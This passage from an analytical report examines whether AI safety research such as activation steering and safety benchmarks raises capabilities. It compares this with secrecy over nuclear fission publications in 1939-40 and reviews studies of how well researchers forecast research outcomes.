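| Qwen2.5 7B, graduate-level science (GPQA) | 30.8% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, average of three maths tests | 27.2% | 32.8% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, graduate-level science (GPQA) | 20.2% | 29.3% | 30.3% |

The maths averages overstate the improvement because two of the three tests are short. Qwen solved four more problems out of 30 on one and five more out of 40 on the other. On the third test, which has 500 problems, its score rose only from 72.8% to 76.2%.

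Other researchers have combined steering with training. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), trained steering vectors raised a model's average score on six maths tests from 21.5% to 25.8%, about 60% of the gain from training the whole model. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) reports that a vector fitted on maths also helped four small models with logic and coding. The share of problems they solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 4 to 9 percentage points in logic and by 1.5 to 3 in coding.

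Some of these gains may come from changing how the answer starts. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025), steering made Gemma 2 2B start its answers to maths problems with the word "If". Accuracy with steering was 13%, compared with 16% from just putting "If" at the start of the answer. The best steering method also did much worse than a prompt with eight worked examples, so a developer who can write a good prompt would have had little use for steering on these tasks.

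By 2026, reasoning had become a routine application of steering. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) lists it alongside safety and persona control. *RealControlBench* (2026) includes a test of whether steering improves mathematical accuracy. To guard against settings that work only by chance, researchers compute the steering vector from 160 problems, choose its strength on another 60, and then test it once on the remaining 280 and on two other competitions.

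Zou and colleagues' forecast was therefore slightly wrong. They ruled out only broad improvements, but vectors made from one kind of problem have repeatedly helped with others, which is fairly broad even though each vector is made for a particular purpose. Tang and colleagues compared their method with a similar one from 2024, so the lag after *Representation Engineering* was only a year. The measured gains are all in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and many are modest.

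The counterfactual share is probably also low. Other researchers had already steered models by adding differences between activations, and had edited activations to make answers more truthful. Zou and colleagues grouped such methods under one name, improved them and showed that they worked for many concepts. Højer and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both cite this work for the basic approach, so it probably made applying the methods to reasoning easier, but someone else could have done that using the earlier research.

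### Testing a method for capability gains

Authors can also measure side effects by comparing how a method changes safety and general performance, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. A method passes if it improves safety but not general performance.

The result of a benchmark test depends on how hard authors try to find a gain. If Zou and colleagues had steered a model towards honesty and then given it maths problems, they might well have found no improvement, which would have supported their forecast. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask for a more demanding test, which measures whether a method "can be used to increase general capabilities". For steering, that would have meant making a vector from examples of good reasoning, as Højer and colleagues later did. This experiment needed no new technique and could have revealed the side effect before publication.

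Authors who find a capability gain through such a search have also done capability research. Reporting the gain gives other developers the idea, but leaving it out prevents readers from judging how thorough the test was. Fluri and colleagues' policy of removing capability ideas creates the same problem for readers.

No version of the test can detect a gain that depends on something nobody has built yet. In 2017, experiments with simulated robots and Atari games could not have measured how much RLHF would contribute to ChatGPT five years later. A result showing no gain is therefore good evidence about direct and immediate use, but almost none about work that the paper might inspire.

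### The Safetywashing study

The test also requires a safety metric that measures something other than capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks meet this condition. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety progress, which they think companies do for public relations and researchers do to win grants. Hendrycks, Mazeika and several others who wrote *Representation Engineering* also worked on this paper.

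They first gave each model a single capabilities score. They took the results of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense, and put every benchmark on the same scale. Each model's score was a weighted sum of its results, with the weights chosen to make the scores vary as much as possible between models. The scores captured about 71% of the variation in the results, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. Among the models they list as examples, Mixtral 8x22B scored highest, at 4.85, and the smallest Qwen 1.5 model scored −7.56.

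They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed:

correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, assuming no ties. If two rankings of five models differ only in that the top two are swapped, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 90%. A reversed order gives −100%. Ren and colleagues scored every safety benchmark with higher scores meaning safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

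| Field | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|
| Human preferences | 79% for MT-Bench, 62% for Chatbot Arena |
| Ethics | 82% for moral knowledge, −50% for ethical behaviour in games, −67% for avoiding flattery of the user's views |
| Bias | −37% to 33% on three tests |
| Common misconceptions | 81% for TruthfulQA |
| Overseeing systems that people cannot fully evaluate | 78% for GPQA, 89% for QuALITY |
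| Calibration | 20% or 96%, depending on the metric (compared with accuracy) |
| Resisting adversarial inputs | 46% to 82% for older text tests, −28% to −43% for jailbreaks |
| Lack of dangerous knowledge | −81% to −88% |

For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capabilities. One of these was GPQA, which was meant to support experiments on overseeing advanced AI. Tang and colleagues later used it to measure their gain in reasoning.

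The choice of calibration metric can matter a lot. The Brier score, which had the 96% correlation, combines a penalty for poor calibration with a penalty for uncertain answers. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but by Ren and colleagues' decomposition the first scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, where lower is better. A researcher comparing Brier scores across models could therefore mistake greater accuracy for better calibration. Root mean square calibration error leaves out the penalty for uncertain answers, and its correlation with accuracy was only 20%.

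Ren and colleagues repeated much of the analysis on 27 base models, which had not been fine-tuned for chat, and mostly found the same pattern. The correlation was 70% for TruthfulQA and −66% for avoiding flattery. This is a useful check, but the same researchers did it with the same method, and many of the base models were earlier versions of the chat models. The smaller correlations are also imprecise. Ren and colleagues call a correlation low if it is below 40%, but with 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true value from about 0% to 70%.

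The TruthfulQA result casts some doubt on *Representation Engineering*, which used large gains on that benchmark as evidence of greater honesty. It does not refute the claim, because the correlation is across different models, while the paper compared different ways of using the same model. Steering could make one model more honest even if more capable models generally do better on the test. But a higher score could also come from the model using its knowledge better, so the score alone does not establish greater honesty.

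The correlations show that greater capability often raises safety scores, but an author deciding whether to publish needs to know whether the safety work will raise capability. A method that improves a benchmark strongly correlated with capability deserves a closer look, since it may have worked by making the model more capable. A weak correlation offers only limited reassurance, because a method can improve a distinct safety property and still contain an idea that others use to advance capabilities.

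Ren and colleagues also conclude that it is "difficult to predict ahead of time" which benchmarks are unrelated to capabilities. As evidence, they give plausible arguments for and against several fields, then show that benchmarks within one field can give opposite results. However, they did not ask researchers to guess the correlations before calculating them. Some would probably have been easy to guess, such as the strong correlation for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the negative correlations for benchmarks that measure lack of dangerous knowledge, which Ren and colleagues call obvious.

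## Nuclear fission papers in 1939 and 1940

In 1939, a few physicists feared that individual results on nuclear fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus, would help someone build a bomb. They made this forecast before publishing the results, and they were right. They had an advantage over most people who judge AI papers, because their forecasts depended heavily on a single number.

### Neutrons per fission

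A neutron that hits a uranium nucleus can split it in two. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) report in *Nuclear Fission* that this releases about 200 million electron volts of energy, whereas the most energetic chemical reactions release only a few electron volts. But the energy from one nucleus is too small to matter outside a laboratory. Producing useful energy requires a chain reaction, in which each fission releases new neutrons that cause other fissions.

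Let ν be the average number of neutrons that a fission releases, and f the fraction of them that go on to split another nucleus. The others escape or disappear into other atoms. The multiplication factor is:

k = ν × f

Suppose a chain reaction starts with 1,000 fissions:

| k | Fissions in the 10th later generation | Fissions in the 100th later generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 349 | 0.03 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
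| 1.1 | 2,594 | 13.8 million |

If each fission causes an average of k further fissions, the reaction dies out when k is below 1. At 0.9, the first 1,000 fissions lead to about 10,000 in total, since the sum is 1,000/(1 − k). A reactor running at constant power has a k of exactly 1. If k were 2, a single fission would lead to about 2.4 × 10^24 after 80 doublings, roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. In June 1939, the German physicist Siegfried Flügge published a calculation that a large enough mass of uranium would react in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

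If each fission had released fewer than one neutron on average, no reactor or bomb of any design could have worked, even if every neutron caused another fission. To sustain a chain reaction, half of the neutrons had to cause another fission if the average was 2, but only 29% if it was 3.5. Physicists at Columbia University in New York estimated an average of about 2 in 1939, and a group in Paris estimated 3.5. The correct value is about 2.5.

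### Forecasts before and after the discovery of fission

In 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, said that anyone who expected to use atomic energy with existing means and knowledge was "talking moonshine". He was thinking mainly of machines that fired protons at atoms. Only about one proton in 100 million caused a reaction, so the machines used far more energy than they released. Einstein made similar remarks in 1934. Niels Bohr said in 1936 that practical nuclear energy seemed more remote as physicists learned more. As Badash and colleagues explain, these scientists judged known processes fairly well but did not expect a nucleus to break into large pieces.

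Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933. He patented the idea and had the British government keep the patent secret. But the historian Alex Wellerstein told Katja Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that Szilard did not know of any reaction that would work. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary" and thinks other physicists had good reasons for doubting him. Szilard first thought beryllium would work, and later indium, but neither did. In December 1938, he gave up and asked to withdraw the patent. A month later, after hearing that German chemists had split uranium, he cabled London to ignore his request.

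The discovery of fission made a neutron chain reaction much easier to think of. In the previous six years, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of one. Once news of fission spread, three other physicists did so independently within about a week, according to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. One was Enrico Fermi, who had recently arrived at Columbia. Szilard later recalled that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%, and that a colleague replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. Hindsight may have made this account neater, but letters from 1939 confirm that Szilard wanted secrecy.

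### The decisions, paper by paper

On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the group in Paris. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes the letter and what followed. Szilard explained that bombs might be possible if fission released more than one neutron, and that physicists might then have to stop publishing. He promised to send a telegram if they agreed to do so. Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie two days later about his own fission research but did not mention secrecy. When no telegram came, the Paris group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March, it published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

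The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent two papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. One of them, *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons* (Szilard and Zinn, 1939), reported that a fission might release more than one neutron. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to hold the papers back. Fermi thought secrecy was wrong in principle but accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to delay publication.

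On 31 March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan.

Joliot-Curie refused in early April. He believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and expected copies to reach Germany anyway. If his group lost credit for its discoveries, it might also struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which he thought was much closer than a bomb. A news report made matters worse by mistakenly saying that a group in Washington had already published the Paris result. That group had only seen a few delayed neutrons, too few to sustain a chain reaction. The official American history,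 *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, gives the apparent reason for his refusal as a letter that someone had sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the plan.

Columbia then released its papers, and on 22 April the Paris group published its estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high, but the true number was above 1. Within days, physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. German officials met on 29 April and decided to obtain all the uranium in the country.

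*New report* (2015), a summary by the AI safety institute MIRI of a study by Grace, concludes that the publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. The publication certainly prompted early action, but it is less clear how much of that action would have happened anyway. Physicists everywhere already knew about fission, and any laboratory with a strong neutron source could try to count the neutrons. But Weart found that only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing such experiments that March, so silence might have delayed others by some months. After April, silence would have come too late, and in May *Control of the Chain Reaction involved in Fission of the Uranium Nucleus* (Adler and von Halban, 1939) openly discussed the danger of an explosion.

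Other authors had to decide for themselves whether to publish, and some judged badly. In June 1939, Rudolf Peierls in Birmingham hesitated to publish a paper on critical mass, the amount of material needed for a chain reaction. He went ahead because he thought that a chain reaction was very unlikely in ordinary uranium and that nobody could separate enough uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily. Bohr had said in April that making a bomb would take the entire efforts of a country. Both men assumed that a bomb would need an impractically large amount of uranium-235. In the spring of 1940, Peierls and Otto Frisch calculated that a few kilograms would be enough.

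By then Szilard was withholding a paper of his own, which concluded that a reactor would probably work. He next asked Fermi not to publish a measurement, made with Herbert Anderson, of how many neutrons carbon absorbs. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium-235 more readily. If the moderator absorbs many neutrons, f falls and k drops below 1. Graphite, a form of carbon, was much easier to obtain than heavy water, the main alternative, and the measurement suggested that it would work. Fermi lost his temper at Szilard's request, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, eventually persuaded him to keep the number secret.

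In May 1940, Louis Turner at Princeton sent Szilard a paper about uranium-238, which makes up over 99% of natural uranium. Turner predicted that in a reactor the isotope would absorb neutrons and turn into a new element that would split easily. The element was plutonium, which was later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication.

The *Physical Review* of 15 June 1940 contained a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step in making plutonium from uranium. They had made element 93, now called neptunium, which decays into plutonium. According to Weart, they did not see what their work had to do with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the publication. The letter did not lead to a German plutonium bomb, because making enough plutonium requires a working reactor, and Germany never had one during the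 war.

The protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a committee that reviewed fission papers before publication. Journal editors agreed to cooperate, and within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published about fission, without any government involvement.

### Did the graphite secret hold Germany back?

In the usual story, Fermi's silence helped keep Germany from building a working reactor. Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured neutron absorption in German graphite in January 1941 and found it too high. Germany gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart wrote in 1976 that publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

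Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this, using German wartime reports and modern calculations. Physicists express absorption as the target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron, here in millibarns. A German colleague had calculated that a chain reaction was possible only if the moderator's value was at most 7.8. Bothe and Jensen measured 9.2 for their graphite and attributed 7.5 of it, give or take 1, to the carbon itself. Park and colleagues corrected the wartime measurements:

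| Material | Absorption (millibarns) | Impurities (equivalent parts of boron per million) |
|---|---|---|
| German Siemens graphite | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Early American graphite (AGS/AGX) | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| American Speer graphite | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Graphite made for the first reactor (AGOT) | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | – |

Boron absorbs neutrons about 200,000 times as readily as carbon, so five boron atoms per million in graphite roughly double its absorption. Bothe therefore overestimated the absorption of carbon, but he was right that his graphite was a poor moderator. A reactor made from it would have had to be impractically large.

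Fermi's secret measurement, 3.0, was also less reliable than usually described. It is close to the modern value for pure carbon, but his graphite was impure and should have given a higher result. Park and colleagues think errors in his method made his result too low. A repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9.

If Fermi had published, Bothe might have suspected impurities sooner. But Wilhelm Hanle, another German physicist, found the boron within months. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the boron and still rejected graphite because it believed that nobody could make a purer kind. Germany was also short of coke, which it needed to make both graphite and steel. However, a Siemens manager said in 1947 that the company could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940. Park and colleagues suspect that he meant graphite purified by heating, which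 does not remove boron.

The Americans also needed more than Fermi's number. In May 1942, a test with graphite from an unusually pure Pennsylvania petroleum coke gave a k of 0.995, at which each initial fission leads to only about 200 in total. Slightly purer graphite could bring k above 1. The government then took over the production capacity of the largest graphite manufacturer, and the first reactor started on 2 December 1942.

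The case against the usual story is strong because it explains why the German army rejected graphite even after learning of the boron. Withholding the measurement probably made little difference. MIRI similarly thinks that Szilard's efforts as a whole probably slowed the German project but may not have mattered much. Szilard correctly predicted what the graphite measurement would be used for, but an author deciding whether to publish also has to predict whether secrecy will make a difference.

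### Why the forecast was possible

Szilard's forecast became useful only once physicists knew of a mechanism for a chain reaction. In 1934, he could describe what a chain reaction would require, but he knew of no reaction that met those requirements, and a ban on publishing about beryllium or indium would have been unnecessary. After the discovery of fission, he could say which experiments mattered and why.

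Physicists also had a threshold they could measure. Fermi and Szilard disagreed about how likely a chain reaction was, but they agreed that it depended on the number of neutrons each fission released. An experiment could therefore settle much of their disagreement within weeks. The carbon measurement similarly helped to show whether a graphite reactor could reach a k of 1.

Turning these results into a bomb took few new ideas but an enormous amount of work. Ord calls the step from a chain reaction to the idea of a uranium-235 bomb very small. But the American bomb project employed about a thousandth of the country's population at its peak, and the bombs came more than six years after the Paris estimate. No one foresaw the whole path. In March 1939, Szilard thought that one type of bomb would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane.

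Safety findings in AI rarely meet all of these conditions. Activation steering probably comes closest, because researchers could have tested it on reasoning immediately. But they had no threshold for judging whether a gain would matter, only scores that might rise by a few points. With induction heads, even the path to a gain was uncertain, because it depended on architectures that other people had yet to design. The developers of RLHF could measure whether users preferred their models, but not how much money a popular chatbot would attract.

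Fission is a single famous case, so it is weak evidence of how often scientists' fears come true. Ord warns against treating the history of the bomb as a guide to AI, because AI is not a weapon and companies may play a larger part in developing it. Secrecy was also easier to organise in 1939. Szilard needed the cooperation of only a few laboratories and journals, yet one refusal was enough to defeat his plan.

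## How well researchers predict research outcomes in measured tests

Measuring how often forecasts of side effects come true would require collecting forecasts about many papers before the outcomes are known, then scoring all of them. Famous cases such as RLHF and nuclear fission cannot show this rate. No study appears to have collected and scored such forecasts for capability side effects. Hendrycks and Mazeika call some of these effects predictable but did not test whether researchers can predict them, and the risk sheets in safety papers are too few and too vague to score. Other studies have scored forecasts of related outcomes, from the result of a single experiment to the use of a medical discovery decades later.

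### Which of two ideas will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave forecasters descriptions of two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways to jailbreak a chatbot. They asked them to predict which idea had scored better on most of the benchmarks in a published comparison, a task where random guessing would be right half the time.

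The human forecasters, 25 language-processing researchers, judged pairs from topics they knew, such as alignment or reasoning. Five people judged each of 45 difficult pairs, spending about nine minutes on each. The majority was right about 22 pairs, or 48.9%. The best person in each topic, picked after the scores were in, reached only 60%. Individuals agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, which is weak evidence of a shared view because five people guessing at random would agree with their own majority 69% of the time.

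With only 45 pairs, such a group's true accuracy could be between about 34% and 63%. The experts may therefore be slightly better than chance, but not reliable.

Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It got 64.4% of the experts' pairs right and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Without the fine-tuning it scored about 52%. This suggests that descriptions of ideas contain some information about how well they will work, and that a forecaster can learn to use it from thousands of examples with known results. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, the system was right 21 times. Guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes the same approach with smaller models and 11,488 pairs.

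### Ratings before and after the experiments

In Si, Hashimoto and Yang's *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), reviewers rated ideas for new ways of prompting language models from 1 to 10. Then 43 researchers each spent an average of about 100 hours carrying out one randomly assigned idea. New reviewers rated the resulting papers without knowing whether a person or a language model had thought of each idea.

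The correlations in the table compare each idea's early and later ratings.

| Ideas and rating | Average before | Average after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 human ideas, effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.02 |
| 19 human ideas, overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.16 |
| 24 model ideas, effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 0.17 |
| 24 model ideas, overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | −0.09 |

The reviewers predicted the average effectiveness of the human ideas almost exactly but could hardly tell which ones would be effective. An accurate average is little help to an author deciding about one paper. The sample is small, though, and a true correlation of 0.4 could easily have produced these results. The later ratings are also noisy, which would lower the measured correlation even if the early forecasts were good.

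Si and colleagues read the reviewers' comments to find out what had gone wrong. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how exciting that would be. One said the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Afterwards, reviewers noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable metrics and high computing costs. People worried about side effects can make the same mistake if they assume a safety technique will work as well as it could. For instance, Hobbhahn and Chan's forecast of a tenfold saving assumed a breakthrough.

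### Tests of research taste

Researchers also need to choose good experiments, a skill often called research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared this skill in 20 models and 24 human experts on eight machine learning tasks, such as selecting pretraining data. Each participant proposed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the participant used the results to plan the next ones. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one processor.

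A model that matches the best expert's score with half the compute gets a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This result measures how fast someone improves with frequent feedback. A bad guess shows up in the next score, a few hours later, whereas an author forecasting a side effect may wait years for any feedback.

Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method on four tasks. The multiplier for Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's multiplier fell by a similar proportion. Neither drop was statistically significant, but both fit the idea that much of the skill depends on a clear measure of success.

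A separate test came closer to pure forecasting. Models read the history of a series of experiments and predicted the score of the next one, for 1,173 experiments. Errors are measured in units of the typical change between consecutive scores. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61, and random variation makes an average error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models closed about half the gap between those two figures, so they still made substantial avoidable errors even when predicting only one experiment ahead. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test people on this task or test anyone's ability to choose problems worth solving.

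*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judgment of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced safety researchers rated proposals written by a language model. Before discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only an estimated 53% of the time. This rose to 68% after discussion, when only strongly confident judgments were counted. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs with a large gap in ratings, on which agreement was 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time.

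Nobody carried out the proposals, so the study cannot show who was right. But disagreement does limit how accurate the judges can be. If two people each pick the better proposal with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that they agree is:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement of 53% corresponds to a p of about 62%. If the researchers tend to make the same mistakes, their accuracy is lower. They were judging which project in their own field is better for safety, a question they presumably think about more often than side effects.

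### Two committees for the same papers

Peer reviewers see the finished paper, including its results. In 2021, the organisers of the NeurIPS conference sent a random tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. If the committees had decided at random with the same acceptance rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. About half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other.

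The committees agreed least about which papers were exceptional. One committee chose 29 papers for a talk or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This matters for predicting side effects because a few exceptional papers probably cause most of them.

Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns, which is the closest these studies come to an advance judgment of harm. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with three in common. The expected overlap by chance was less than one paper, so the flags were not random. But only one committee flagged each of the other 39 papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to reviewers' uncertainty about which papers to flag. A question about capability side effects could be more specific and so might produce more agreement, but the forecasts could still be wrong.

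### Reviewers' scores and later citations

NeurIPS had run a similar experiment in 2014, with 166 papers. Seven years later, its organisers traced all the papers they could and compared each one's reviewer scores with its citation count (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). They used the logarithm of the count so that a few highly cited papers would not dominate the result.

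| Reviewers' score | Papers | Correlation with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 414 accepted | 0.05 |
| Potential for major impact | 414 accepted | 0.16 |
| Reviewer's confidence in the review | 414 accepted | 0.25 |
| Quality | 680 rejected | 0.22 |

Reviewers had judged whether each paper might have a major impact, but a correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in citations. Their confidence in their reviews predicted citations better, perhaps because clear papers are easier both to review and to build on. Accepted papers all had fairly high quality scores, and this narrow range makes a strong correlation less likely. Even so, reviewers seem better at recognising weak papers than at identifying influential ones. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

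The organisers' forecasts about the whole conference were much more accurate. Before the 2014 results were known, Corinna Cortes predicted that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Neil Lawrence predicted 20%. The committees disagreed on 26%.

### Authors and their own papers

Authors know their work better than reviewers do, but they are biased in its favour. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked authors at NeurIPS 2021 for the probability that each of their papers would be accepted. The survey included the conference's recent acceptance rate, about 21%. The median answer was 70%, and the conference accepted 26%.

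Rastogi and colleagues found that authors predicted the acceptance of their own papers less accurately than if they had all answered 25%. The authors' average Brier scores (here the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) were between 0.33 and 0.44 depending on the group, compared with about 0.19 for a constant answer of 25%. Authors' low estimates were fairly accurate, but above 35%, a higher estimate did not mean a higher chance of acceptance.

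Part of the problem was that the committees' decisions were partly random. But co-authors also disagreed with each other 32% of the time about which of two joint papers made the greater scientific contribution. By the formula above, 68% agreement corresponds to an individual accuracy of 80%, assuming that there is a right answer.

Rankings were more useful than probabilities. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, asked authors at another large conference, ICML 2023, to rank their own submissions, and counted citations over 16 months. They had usable data on 797 authors and 1,527 papers. Authors' top-ranked papers received 20 citations on average, twice as many as their lowest-ranked ones. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one of their authors. The 797 authors could have ranked at most 797 of the 1,527 papers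 first, so by chance that group would have included at most about 11 of the 22.

Among accepted papers, those their authors ranked highest averaged 27.4 citations, and those they ranked lowest averaged 13.8. Ranking the same authors' papers by final review score instead gave a smaller gap, 25.6 against 17.6, which was not statistically significant. The most cited paper had 979 citations. Its authors had ranked it first, but reviewers had scored it below the authors' other submissions.

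This is the best evidence here that authors have useful private knowledge about what will follow from their work. Some of the effect may come from authors promoting the papers they like best, although it remained after Su and colleagues adjusted for self-citations and early posting online. The rankings also don't give probabilities, and only 4% of the top-ranked papers got more than 100 citations. Most importantly, a citation count doesn't show what the citing papers did. A safety paper could get hundreds of citations from other safety papers without affecting capabilities. Sixteen months would also have been far too short to detect the effect of the 2017 RLHF paper.

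### Papers that sleep for decades

Some papers receive little attention for many years and then become influential. Researchers who study citations call them sleeping beauties. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for them among 22 million papers, using a "beauty coefficient":

B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t)

Here c_t is the number of citations the paper receives in year t after publication. ℓ_t is the number it would have received that year if its citations had risen in a straight line from the first year to the peak year, and the sum covers the years up to the peak. A paper whose citations rise by one a year to a peak of ten has a B of 0. A paper with no citations until it peaks at ten in year 10 has a B of 45, and if the same jump comes in year 20, B is 95.

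Ke and colleagues found no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Citations to most papers peak within a few years and then decline, so an author who has seen no effect by then usually has good reason to expect none later. But many of the most extreme sleeping beauties became influential more than 50 years after publication, often in a different discipline. Standard citation models, in which papers attract attention early or never, cannot predict such late influence.

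One of the longest sleepers was a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson on what is now called principal component analysis, a way of finding the directions in which data vary most. Zou and colleagues used a similar calculation to find steering directions in language models. But scientists were using the technique long before citations of Pearson's paper surged, so a late surge can mean that people have started crediting a paper whose idea they already used.

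### From papers to patents and medical treatment

Patents and medical guidelines are closer to practical use. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) looked for application-oriented work among sleeping beauties in physics, chemistry and engineering, because these papers may be delayed inventions. Medicine has much larger studies of whether anyone can predict such uses.

Hutchins, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research*, trained a program to predict whether a clinical trial or guideline would ever cite a paper. The program used the paper's subject and the citations it received in its first two years. Its predictions were right 84% of the time. This is only slightly better than always answering "no", which would be right about 80% of the time because only about a fifth of research articles ever get a clinical citation.

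Their F1 score of 0.56 is more informative. It combines the share of positive forecasts that come true with the share of clinically cited papers that the program identifies. If the two shares were equal, each would be 56%, so 44% of the positive forecasts would be wrong and the program would miss 44% of the papers that did get a clinical citation.

Hutchins and colleagues also compared a version of the program with experts who had rated the clinical impact of published papers. They used AUC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5. The experts scored 0.64 and the program 0.85. The comparison is slightly unfair to the experts, because they were rating clinical impact and not the chance of a citation.

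This program can't inform the decision to publish a paper, because it needs two years of reactions to the published version. Basic research also takes longer to reach patients. After 20 years, clinical articles had cited 30% of papers about people but only 14% of those with no human focus. They had cited none of the 1984 papers on circadian rhythms that led to a Nobel Prize in 2017.

There is some evidence that a paper's later uses can be predicted without early reactions to it. *Deep forecasting of translational impact in medical research* used titles, abstracts and other publication data for 43.3 million papers to predict which would appear in patents, guidelines or policy documents, with an AUC above 0.9. This seriously challenges the view that distant uses are unpredictable. But some of that accuracy probably comes from easy distinctions between subjects, such as a drug trial and a study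 of yeast genes, which would not help an author choosing between two interpretability papers.

A study of a single field supports this explanation. *What predicts citation counts and translational impact in headache research* analysed 8,600 papers from three journals. Its best models reached an AUC of 0.81 for predicting how often other papers would cite them over five years, but only 0.71 for predicting their use in guidelines or policy. The second model was trained on far less data, which could also explain its lower score.

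### Why distant uses should be harder to forecast

These studies do not directly measure how accuracy changes with distance, because each used a different task and different forecasters. Authors who ranked their finished papers by likely importance even did better than experts who had nine minutes to choose between two unfamiliar ideas. The main reason to expect accuracy to decline with distance is what a forecaster has to know.

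Whether a method works depends mostly on the method and the test. For a capability side effect to occur, the method must work, and another team must then notice the result, find a use for it that improves general capabilities, and make that use work in a large model. If each of these four steps has a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of a side effect is 0.7⁴, or 24%. A forecaster who overestimates every step by ten percentage points gets 41%, about three times the 13% from a forecaster who underestimates every step by the same amount.

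Some of the steps also depend on things that do not exist yet, as the path from RLHF to ChatGPT did in 2017, and the range of possible uses grows with time. The forecasters in Wen and colleagues' study chose between two options, while someone forecasting a side effect has to think of the use before estimating its probability.

Lack of practice makes this worse. Nobody has a collection of known side effects comparable to the 6,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 learned from.

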